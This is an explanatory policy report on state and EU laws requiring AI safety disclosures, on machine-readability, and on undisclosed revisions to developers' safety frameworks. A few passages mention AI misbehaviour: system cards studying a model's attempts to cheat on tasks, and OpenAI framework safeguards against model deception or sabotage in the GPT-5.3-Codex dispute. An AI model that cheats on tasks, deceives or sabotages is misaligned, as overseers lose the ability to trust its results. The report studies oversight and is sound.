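# Accessibility and machine-readability of mandated AI safety disclosures

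## Which AI safety disclosures are mandatory, and what makes them usable

Mandated disclosure is information that a law requires a company or agency to publish or to file with a public authority, such as company accounts or food labels. In the past few years, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of advanced artificial intelligence to describe in writing how they test their models for dangerous abilities, what the tests found and, in some cases, what went wrong afterwards. The European Union's AI Act also requires disclosures, and it covers a much wider range of systems.

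### What the laws require

California was the first state to act, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York then rewrote its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* to align it with SB 53, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats long passages of both. The three therefore share key terms. A frontier model is a broadly capable AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

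Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out their protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Other records, mainly reports of critical safety incidents, go to a state agency. Critical safety incidents include four kinds of serious event, such as death or injury caused by loss of control over a model.

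| Law | Disclosure | Recipient | From | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI framework; transparency reports | Anyone, on the developer's website | January 2026 | Yes, with redactions |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | No; the legislature and governor get anonymised totals each year |
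| New York RAISE Act | Frontier AI framework; transparency reports | Anyone, on the developer's website | 1 January 2027 | Yes, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act | Incidents; internal-use summaries; a statement of identity and ownership | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | No for incidents and summaries; the office publishes a list of companies that filed statements |
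| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency reports; later the framework and an independent audit report | Anyone, on the developer's website | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Yes, with redactions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incidents; internal-use summaries; a statement of identity and ownership | Illinois Emergency Management Agency; incidents also to the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | No for incidents and summaries; the agency publishes a list of companies that filed statements |
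| EU AI Act | Summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model | Anyone | August 2025 | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and serious incidents, for the most capable general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | August 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act | Registration of high-risk systems | EU database | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly |

The EU duties for high-risk systems, meaning those in fields such as biometrics, education and employment, now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Both dates are later than the original Act provided. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported the political deal on the new timetable in May.

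U.S. disclosure requirements could change too. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the California and New York laws possible prime targets for an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules. Bills in Congress would create mandatory federal duties, including incident reporting and independent audits, but none has become law, according to Tam's November 2026 overview, *United States*. Connecticut has a narrower statute on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same trend towards published safety frameworks.

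Under the state laws, the public can read whatever a developer posts on its website, except for the parts it redacts. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are held by a state agency and are exempt from public-records law, so the agency can refuse to release them.

None of the three states collects the public documents in one place. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of large developers that have filed their statements, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's registration portal has already opened. Researchers can use these lists to see which companies' websites to search, but the lists do not index the reports themselves. New York could go further without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional publication rules, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that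 California's agency has no comparably broad rulemaking power.

### Why outside readers matter

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a response to an evidence problem, in which policymakers may entrench bad rules by acting too early or may leave the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and relies on others to check it.

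It is less settled who will do the checking. The Carnegie study assigns it to government bodies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The group opposes adopting SB 53 nationally, but the text of the statute largely supports its objection. The statute penalizes false statements and broken commitments but does not provide for routine inspections or audits. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. If the objection is right, journalists, academics and non-profit groups will have to do much of the checking, and how much they can do will depend partly on the form of the documents they receive.

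### Five properties of a usable record

A published record is usable only if readers can find it, open it without paying or asking permission, extract its facts with software, compare it with other records, and retrieve its earlier versions.

Disclosures are easiest to find where a central register exists, meaning one official place that lists or holds every disclosure made under a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* describes the US government's data portal as a point of entry that directs users to data on other agencies' sites and does not usually store the data itself. An index of that kind makes files easy to find, but if an agency moves or deletes a file, the index's link to it breaks. A register that holds the documents can also keep their old versions.

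Comparing disclosures depends on consistent terms and names across documents. Two developers may both report a "biology score" but mean different tests. A developer may also refer to the same model by a product name in a transparency report and by a version number in an incident report. The usual remedies are a schema and a persistent identifier. A schema is a published list of fields, with their meanings and allowed values, that every record must follow. A persistent identifier is a code for a model or company that stays the same across records and over time.

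In practice, a disclosure can have one of these properties without the other, as the state laws show. Anyone can open a transparency report on a company's website for free. All three statutes list seven basic items for the report, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which would fit naturally into table columns. But a developer may put them in a larger document such as a system card, which describes a model's tests, results and safeguards. A researcher who downloaded forty of these PDFs would still have to extract the items to build a table. Incident reports are closed to the public, but they may well turn out to be the most uniform records in the system. Each state must set up a reporting mechanism with the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

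The three laws barely address earlier versions. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to keep the old text online, so readers may need their own saved copy to check the justification against the actual change.

There is a reasonable case against making records too uniform, because methods for testing AI models change quickly. A schema with fields for today's tests could push developers to keep running them after they stop being informative. The worry about premature rules that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe applies to data fields as much as to safety standards. It applies much less to facts such as a release date or the name of an outside evaluator, which any future schema would presumably still contain.

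### What counts as machine-readable

Two legal definitions of "machine-readable" are in wide use. The American one, in section 3502 of title 44 of the US Code (reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code*, 2018), covers data in a format that a computer can easily process "without human intervention while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". The OPEN Government Data Act added this definition. Congressional Research Service's *The OPEN Government Data Act* explains that the act is part of the body of law on how federal agencies manage information.

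Article 2 of EU Directive 2019/1024 defines a machine-readable format as a file format whose structure lets software "easily identify, recognise and extract specific data, including individual statements of fact", and the internal structure of those data. The text is available in *Open Data Directive*, an annotated edition by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Under Recital 35, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, a proprietary format can qualify, but a document does not qualify if software cannot easily extract its data.

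Both definitions apply to information held by public bodies, so neither binds an AI company that posts a report on its own website. They are still the best standards available. Taken together, they mean that a record is machine-readable when software can extract each fact from it without a person interpreting the page.

Suppose a row in a system card's results table gives a model's score on a biology test as 41 percent, against a danger threshold of 50 percent. How easily people and software can read that row depends on the file.

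A scanned PDF fails both definitions because it stores each page as an image. Software must first guess at the characters, and a person must then check for errors such as 41 read as 47.

A text PDF stores characters and their positions, so readers can search it and copy from it. But an ordinary one does not record which row and column a number belongs to, for example that 41 is in the row "biology" and the column "score". Software has to infer this from the spacing on the page, and it often fails when a table runs over two pages or has merged headings. Such a file should normally fail the test for machine-readability in Recital 35. It should also fail the American test, because the link between a number and its heading is part of the number's meaning.

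Language models now read PDFs well, and "easily" is a relative term, so a developer might argue that this verdict is out of date. The argument has some force against the American wording, which doesn't explicitly require any file structure, but much less against the European wording, which depends on how the file is built rather than on how capable the reading software is. Even the American definition requires "ensuring" that no meaning is lost, and if a language model misreads two cells in a hundred, a person still has to find the errors.

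Parts of a web page can be easier for software to interpret. HTML, the language of web pages, labels the parts of a document, and the encyclopedia article *Machine-readable data* notes that software can use those labels to assemble outlines and bibliographies. If the developer puts the results in a proper HTML table, software can extract the 41 with its row and column, but if the same result is in a paragraph of prose, HTML labels only the paragraph.

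A spreadsheet with a header row and one test per line meets both definitions. It no longer meets them if its author uses colour, merged cells or a footnote to convey information. For example, if the author shades in red the tests that crossed a threshold, the shading is lost when someone exports the sheet as comma-separated values.

A JSON file with a schema is at the top of the ladder. JSON is a text format that pairs each value with a name, so the line would read as test: biology, score: 41, unit: percent, threshold: 50. JSON meets both definitions even without a schema. A schema makes the scores easier to compare, because software can reject a record that omits the unit and line up scores from several companies in one column, though the tests behind them may not be alike.

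Even a valid JSON file can hold thirty pages of prose in a single field called "summary". The European definition seems to exclude such a file because it refers to individual statements of fact, but the American wording excludes it less clearly. This matters in Illinois, where SB 315 requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format but does not define the term.

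Structure inside a document also matters to disabled readers. A blind reader typically uses a screen reader, a program that turns text into speech or braille. It can't read a scanned image of a page, and it may read an untagged PDF in the wrong order, turning a table into a string of unlabeled numbers. Tags are hidden labels that mark headings, lists, reading order and table column headers, and they let the program announce "biology, score, 41". Data-extraction software needs the same labels, so tagging a document helps both blind readers and researchers who extract its data. Their needs overlap only partly, however. A text description of a chart helps a blind reader a great deal but gives a researcher few of the underlying numbers, while a bare JSON file is easy for a program to process but hard to follow by ear. Article 5 of the Open Data Directive accordingly lists "accessible" and "machine-readable"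 as separate requirements. The three state laws set no accessibility standard for the documents they require.

### The cost of access and the cost of use

Readers may have to pay a fee to access a record. Using it can also take work, because they have to search for it, extract its facts and clean them until they are comparable.

A European directive on public data requires certain "high-value" public datasets to be free of charge, machine-readable, and available through a programming interface and, where relevant, as a bulk download of all the records, according to the European Commission's *European legislation on open data*. For other public documents, the directive allows charges that recover the marginal cost of supplying them. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* describes a plan to repeal the directive and move its rules into the Data Act. COMMUNIA's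 *What the Digital Omnibus means for Open Data* (2026), a brief from a group that campaigns for open access, warns that the new version would permit higher charges. This proposal is separate from the AI omnibus that moved the high-risk dates, and it was still under negotiation in October 2026, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

AI safety documents on company websites are free to access, so the whole burden is the work of using them. If eight developers each release five models a year, and a researcher wants thirty facts from every report at two minutes a fact, extraction takes roughly 40 hours before any checking. A university group could manage that, but it would be a serious obstacle for a local reporter. Each team that starts from the PDFs has to repeat this work, whereas a developer that already has the results in a table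 would need to export them only once.

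## California: safety reports posted on company websites

California is the only state where companies have already had to publish safety documents, because SB 53 took effect a year before its counterparts. How long it takes to find an answer in those documents depends on section 22757.12 of the statute and the choices each company has made under it.

### The publication rules

Section 22757.12 specifies where and when developers must publish but leaves the form almost entirely to them. A large frontier developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework on its own website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. The act defines twelve terms but not "clearly and conspicuously", so it is unclear whether a link at the bottom of a legal page would be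 enough.

Every transparency report must contain seven basic items, but these do not include a model identifier or the report's date. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. Because a system card can serve as the report, the required facts can be on page 3 or page 130, in a paragraph, a table or a picture of a table.

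A developer may redact passages where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements are fairly demanding, but large developers have to publish only summaries of their assessments, and a summary can omit details without showing that anything is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's framework in which the company promises to publish the scope of its testing and its evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, but allows itself to redact or summarise them where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property. SB 53 limits both practices by banning materially false or misleading statements.

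A company that changes its framework must republish it with a justification within 30 days, but no similar duty applies to transparency reports. If a company corrects a test score in a system card three weeks after release, and the model has not changed, section 22757.12 does not require the company to mark or date the correction. Late publication is also hard to prove, because a reader who finds an undated card a month after a model's release can't tell whether it was there on the first day. The reader has to rely on a web archive or on someone who was watching at the time.

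The California Legislature found that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but the operative text sets no file format or schema. Legislators knew this when they voted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It also listed the concessions the bill's backers had made to meet opposition, which were simplifying the disclosure requirements, dropping independent audits, moving assessments of internal use out of public view and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list does not include file formats or registers, so these were probably never in the bill rather than bargained away.

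### Which companies have to publish

A researcher who wants every California framework first has to work out which companies must publish one. That depends partly on how much computing power a company has used to train a model, which companies rarely disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers' openness, found that training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify that the law applies to it. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and will cover only the definitions, not the form of the documents.

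New York's list of filers will identify the large frontier developers. Each must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives business names, addresses, certain owners and contact points for government inquiries. Companies must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership or other material facts change, and failure to file can cost $1,000 a day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The published list will leave out the contact details.

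The department also prescribes the form of the statement, so it could presumably add a line for the web address of each company's framework. The list, which has no equivalent in California, would then work as a basic index of documents.

### What the companies have posted

Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has done much of the collecting that California did not do. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu gathered 43 framework files from twelve developers, nine companion documents, and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Thirty-five of the files came from the companies themselves, fourteen from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, and one from a portal with restricted access. Zhu knew of three more versions but could not retrieve them.

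Seven of the twelve developers have published more than one labelled version, and the table lists one revision for each of these seven. A change is material if it alters how a commitment binds the company, for example by narrowing its scope, moving a threshold or turning "must" into "may". The last column shows the share of material changes that a reader could not fully identify from the company's own account of the revision.

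| Developer | Labelled versions | Revision | Company's account of it | Material changes | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3.0 to 3.1 | List of changes | 27 | 48% |
| Meta | 2 | 1.1 to 2 | List of changes | 81 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 2 | Version 1 to 2026 | List of changes | 21 | 86% |
| Naver | 2 | 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% |
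| OpenAI | 2 | Beta to 2 | List of changes | 42 | 57% |
| xAI | 5 | December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 44 | No account to check |

Even finding the right document can be difficult. Anthropic has two frameworks, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic released the second shortly before SB 53 took effect and said it was written to meet that law and other legal requirements. A reader looking for the company's legal commitments has to start with the compliance framework, which is less well known. Commitments can also move between documents. When Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, it moved its security-audit commitments into a compliance document, and Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that connected the two documents.

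Anthropic's compliance framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosted them, so readers can't check the changelog against the original texts.

Zhu's collection does not include system cards, which vary more than the frameworks do. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a proposal for scoring model documentation, compares recent documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and reports major differences in scope, depth and structure. OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation had the most extensive safety evaluations. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documentation was the most detailed about the behaviour of the whole system, with studies of the model's attempts to cheat on tasks and an assessment of its welfare. Google's Gemini 3 documentation had sections on training data, architecture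 and sustainability as well as safety.

Google also splits its material. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro under its safety framework is a separate PDF on a Google file-storage server, according to the reference list of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessment of AI companies. Google published the Gemini report in 2025, before SB 53 applied. The statute does not specify where a file must be hosted, and a link from the company's own pages is presumably enough.

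### Changes that readers cannot see

To measure how well companies explain their revisions, Zhu broke the frameworks into individual commitments and traced 710 of them across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight pairs came with an account that Zhu could test this way, and they contained 392 material changes. The accounts fully identified 140 of them. For another 134, the accounts described only a class of changes, for example that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive, without specifying which ones. The accounts gave no sign of the remaining 118.

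Leaving additions aside, companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of 306 material changes. Readers could not fully identify 70 percent of the weakenings from the companies' accounts of the changes, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, once tied a threshold for AI-driven research to a pace "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. The later version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", but the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

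Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file with different text but kept the same address or version label, and two of those replacements were material. Two people could therefore download a company's framework a week apart and have different documents, with no reason to suspect it.

These figures need some caution. Language models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The models were versions of Claude, whose maker is one of the companies in the study. Two further models largely agreed with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether changes were identified, partly identified or unidentified fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of that disagreement was about the line between full and partial identification. The finding that accounts miss some changes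 entirely is therefore better supported than the 64 percent figure, which counts partial identification as a failure. That figure also fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

There is little sign that SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow. The share of changes that readers could not fully identify was 60 percent in the three explained revisions before January 2026 and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to show an effect in either direction, and the later group includes Naver, a South Korean company that the statute may not cover.

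xAI is a sharper case. It has revised its framework four times, and Zhu found no published account of any of the revisions. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. By then California had required a justification for material modifications for five months. Whether xAI broke the law depends partly on what "material modification" means, which the statute does not define.

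### One question, 35 documents

A reporter might want to know which models deployed in 2026 were tested for biological risk by outside evaluators. Large developers must write about outside evaluators and catastrophic risks, which include help with biological weapons, so this seems easy to find out.

With no official list of models, the reporter starts from the news pages of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If each company deployed four new or substantially modified frontier models during the year, there would be 24 system cards. If Google also issued a separate framework report with each of its four models, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, there would be 28 documents. The reporter also needs the companies' seven frameworks (Anthropic has two) to learn what each company counts as a test for biological risk, which brings the total to 35. At an assumed 80 pages for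 a card, 30 for a framework report and 25 for a framework (OpenAI's has at least 21), these documents would total about 2,200 pages.

Reading all of it at two minutes a page would take 74 hours. A sensible reporter would search instead:

| Task | Documents | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right version and save a copy | 35 | 15 | 8.8 |
| Search cards and reports, then read the passages found | 28 | 30 | 14 |
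| Read the relevant part of each framework | 7 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Have a colleague check each result | 28 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | | | about 32 |

So the job takes about four working days and yields 24 one-word answers. The estimate is based on guesses, and a practised analyst might work twice as fast. A release date takes a couple of minutes to find, but this fact takes longer because it needs judgement. For example, *AI Transparency Atlas* says the GPT-5 documentation includes adversarial testing by several external organisations and assessments of biological risk. The reporter has to work out whether the external organisations did the biological assessments or tested something else.

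A reporter will have to mark some answers "unclear" however long they spend. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but not to name the evaluators or break down their work by type of risk. A sentence such as "external experts tested the model before release" could satisfy the statute without showing whether those experts tested for biological risks. If a card does not mention outside biological testing, there may have been none, or the developer may have left it out of its summary. Smaller frontier developers do not have to mention evaluators. Companies do not have to publish reports on models they use only internally, so those models would not be counted.

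The developer would already know who evaluated each area of risk, and adding a column with those names to a published table would reduce most of this work to minutes.

### Extracting the data by hand

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a sense of how much effort such work takes on a larger scale. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, making 1,300 judgements. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. The team asked the companies to submit reports organised around the indicators, and seven did. The researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI).

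The researchers tried using AI agents, programs that search and read documents with little supervision. The agents found useful material, but the researchers still reviewed every item by hand. The whole edition took a year, though part of that time was spent on lengthy exchanges with the companies rather than on extraction.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although some of the apparent fall must reflect a revised set of indicators and a different group of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies usually published the results of many tests of capability and risk, but often said too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which makes high test scores hard to interpret.

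The index shows that researchers can compare developers if they write a schema, which SB 53 lacks, and fill it in themselves. It can't show whether the law is working, because it measures how much companies disclose and dates from before the law took effect.

Automated methods give cruder results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched for safety-related keywords in the cards of models that anyone can download. Keyword density depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity, with Meta and Google near the top and Alibaba's Qwen models lower down. But a keyword count does not distinguish tests from disclaimers, and the paper notes that many safety sections warn of harmful content without describing how anyone tested for it. *AI Transparency Atlas* checked 100 model cards for whole categories of information.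 Technical categories appeared in more than 90 percent of the cards, and safety-critical ones often in fewer than half. A sample that large almost certainly includes many models below SB 53's computing threshold, so the figures reflect general practice in the field more than compliance with the statute.

Both papers, like the index, suggest that a card's content follows its developer's house style. This makes it risky to compare developers by their cards, because a company with a thin card may have done less testing or may just write shorter cards.

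### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, an outside non-profit, has already used the documents to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project also runs a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies did not announce.

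OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The framework calls for safeguards against behaviour such as deception or sabotage by models in that category. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a failure that would once have been only a broken promise could now bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

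OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, the company believed that the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex had clarified it.

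Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already outperformed other models at completing tasks on its own. It also argued that the company should have fixed any unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

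The episode is some evidence that publication works without any special format. A small group was able to compare two prose documents and make a specific allegation within days of a release, and the company had to answer it. A table would not have settled the dispute, which was about the meaning of a sentence and an ability that OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure.

This case also exposes a weakness in the publication rules. OpenAI put its interpretation of the framework in one model's system card, where someone who consulted only the framework would not have found it. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a new text and a justification if that interpretation was a material modification, but nothing further if it merely explained what the framework had always meant. Readers cannot easily tell which it was. A small non-profit can check one model against one framework, but checking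 every release would mean working through all 35 documents and repeating the exercise whenever a framework changed.

### The case for flexible form

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has argued for leaving the form of disclosures open. It wants public visibility into safety practices without rules locking in technical approaches that may soon be outdated, and it proposes "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can adapt as best practice emerges. The policy thinking behind the statute is similar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the state's expert group, follows an ethos of "trust but verify", and Ziosi and colleagues still treat the right level of detail for frameworks as an open question for California to decide as it implements the law.

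There is evidence for this argument. Wan and colleagues had to revise their indicators substantially after only two editions because the technology had changed, and a statute is much harder to revise than an index. Free-form cards also leave room for subjects that a legislature in 2025 probably would not have thought to list, such as model welfare.

But it supports flexibility about tests, and most of the problems described above involve stable facts such as version numbers and the names of outside evaluators. Researchers have begun to draft common reporting rules even for tests. One example is STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. SB 53 encourages developers to follow industry best practice in their disclosures but does not require it.

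The argument that the burden is low is weaker. In 2024, fourteen companies voluntarily reported on the index's 100 indicators within a few months, and each disclosed information it had not published before, on about 17 indicators on average. The fixed list of questions evidently elicited information that the companies' free-form publications had left out. Participation was lower in 2025, when six of the thirteen companies that the team scored did not prepare a report, but either the effort required or a reluctance to disclose could explain this.

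Keeping old versions online costs companies almost nothing. Marking changes is also inexpensive, because ordinary software can produce a redline, a copy of the new text with every edit visible. Anthropic already publishes redlines for many of its revisions, but did not publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu checked one redlined revision in full, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's two written accounts omitted two of them. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction, in addition to the justification that SB 53 already requires. A redline alone would not quite do that, because it shows minor edits, such as a moved comma, as prominently as dropped commitments.

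Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53's transparency provisions as only partly adequate because the law secures a large volume of disclosure but does not check whether readers understand it. The analysis uses its own list of principles, which others may not share, and a test of readers' comprehension would be unusual in a statute. Still, the volume of disclosure is part of the difficulty. A longer system card gives an expert more to work with but slows a reporter's search, unless the developer also publishes the main facts in a short table.

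## Illinois: a machine-readable requirement for frontier model reports

Of California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois has a rule about the format of safety reports. Section 10(c)(3) of Public Act 104-0538, the enacted version of SB 315, requires large frontier developers to provide their risk summaries "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) includes this rule in its comparison of the three states' laws and lists no counterpart in California or New York.

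The rule covers the four risk summaries that a large developer must put in each transparency report, as in California. It does not cover the seven basic items, although they would be the easiest to put in a table. Smaller frontier developers have no format requirement.

### When the duty starts

Section 10(c) takes effect with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027. The duty applies when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so developers do not have to convert their reports on models already on the market.

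There is some doubt about whether summaries are required in 2027, because they describe assessments made under the developer's framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until 1 January 2028. A company could argue that it has nothing to summarise until then, but this argument is weak. The Act defines a framework as any documented protocols for handling catastrophic risks, and California already requires large developers to have one.

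Lawyers' guides differ on when transparency reports are first required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* puts "beginning January 1, 2028" before a list of duties that includes transparency reports. The date could be read as covering the whole list, but it probably applies only to the first item, the framework, because the list also includes the ownership statement, which the Act plainly requires from 2027. Latham & Watkins' table gives 2027 for disclosure and 2028 for the framework and audit. A cautious company would have its files ready for its first deployment of 2027.

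### Who decides what "machine-readable" means

The Act defines fifteen terms but not "machine-readable," and it does not expressly assign anyone to define the term. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency can prescribe the form of the ownership statement and must design the mechanism for reporting incidents, but Section 10(c) gives it no similar power over transparency reports. The agency could recommend a definition to the legislature in its yearly report, but the first is not due until January 2029.

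Until then the decision rests with the Attorney General, who alone can sue, and with the courts. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The clause's stated purpose should help a court decide, because a format that forces readers to retype a results table before they can check it does little to make verification easier.

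Auditors may be the first to interpret the clause. The independent audits that begin in 2028 cover compliance with all of section 10, including the format rule, so each auditor will have to judge whether the developer's files qualify.

A federal standard could also displace the rule. Under section 17, a developer can comply with the Act by meeting a federal standard that the agency has designated as equivalent. The conditions for designation concern incident reporting, catastrophic risk and audits, not the format of published reports.

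### Two readings of the system-card provision

Paragraph (4) complicates the format rule in paragraph (3). It allows a system card or other long document to satisfy "the applicable paragraph" if the document contains the basic items listed in paragraph (1) or the risk summaries listed in paragraph (2), but it does not mention paragraph (3).

On a strict reading, the format rule still applies in full. A system card satisfies the two paragraphs that the provision names, but the developer must also make the risk summaries machine-readable. It could do so by structuring the card itself or publishing a data file alongside it.

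A lenient reading treats the format rule as part of the duty to provide summaries, because the rule applies to summaries "required under paragraph (2)". On this reading, a developer with a system card has already complied with paragraph (2), so the format rule does not apply and an ordinary PDF is enough.

The strict reading is better supported. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect, and because large developers already publish system cards, the lenient reading would leave paragraph (3) applying to almost nobody. The main argument for the lenient reading is that the drafters may have copied the provision accepting system cards from California's law and added the format rule without considering how the two would interact.

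Law firms have described the duty as unconditional. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that all the summaries must be machine-readable. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which predates the bill's signing, treats machine-readable summaries as part of the report. These client notices would carry little weight in court.

Even the strict reading guarantees very little, because the duty applies to summaries and the Act does not list the fields a summary must include. A company's data file might contain only the sentence "The model did not cross our threshold for biological risk", with no score for a reader to check.

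The format rule does not cover the audit reports either. Within 30 days of receiving one, a large developer must post a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. These reports will describe the auditor's methods and any material deviations from the law, which readers will want to compare across companies and years. The lead auditor has to sign each report, so developers could well post some of them as scans.

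### Schemas that could fill the gap

Like California's law, the Act encourages developers to follow industry best practice, and researchers have drafted several formats that could serve.

The most detailed is a format for individual test results. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, present a schema and public database from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers working on AI evaluation. Each result goes into a JSON file with four main blocks:

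- The source block records whether someone ran the test or copied the result from a paper or leaderboard, and whether the evaluator was the developer or an independent party.
- The model block gives the developer and model name, and the service or software that ran the model.
- The configuration block holds settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.
- The results block holds the score and its uncertainty, the range of possible scores, and whether a higher number is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test.

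An optional fifth block stores the individual questions and answers. Software checks every file for required fields and valid data types before the file enters the database. The schema accepts incomplete records, because a stricter one would exclude most existing results. No block is devoted to the threat a test is meant to assess, the score that would count as dangerous, or the safeguards in place, so the format suits general benchmarks better than safety claims.

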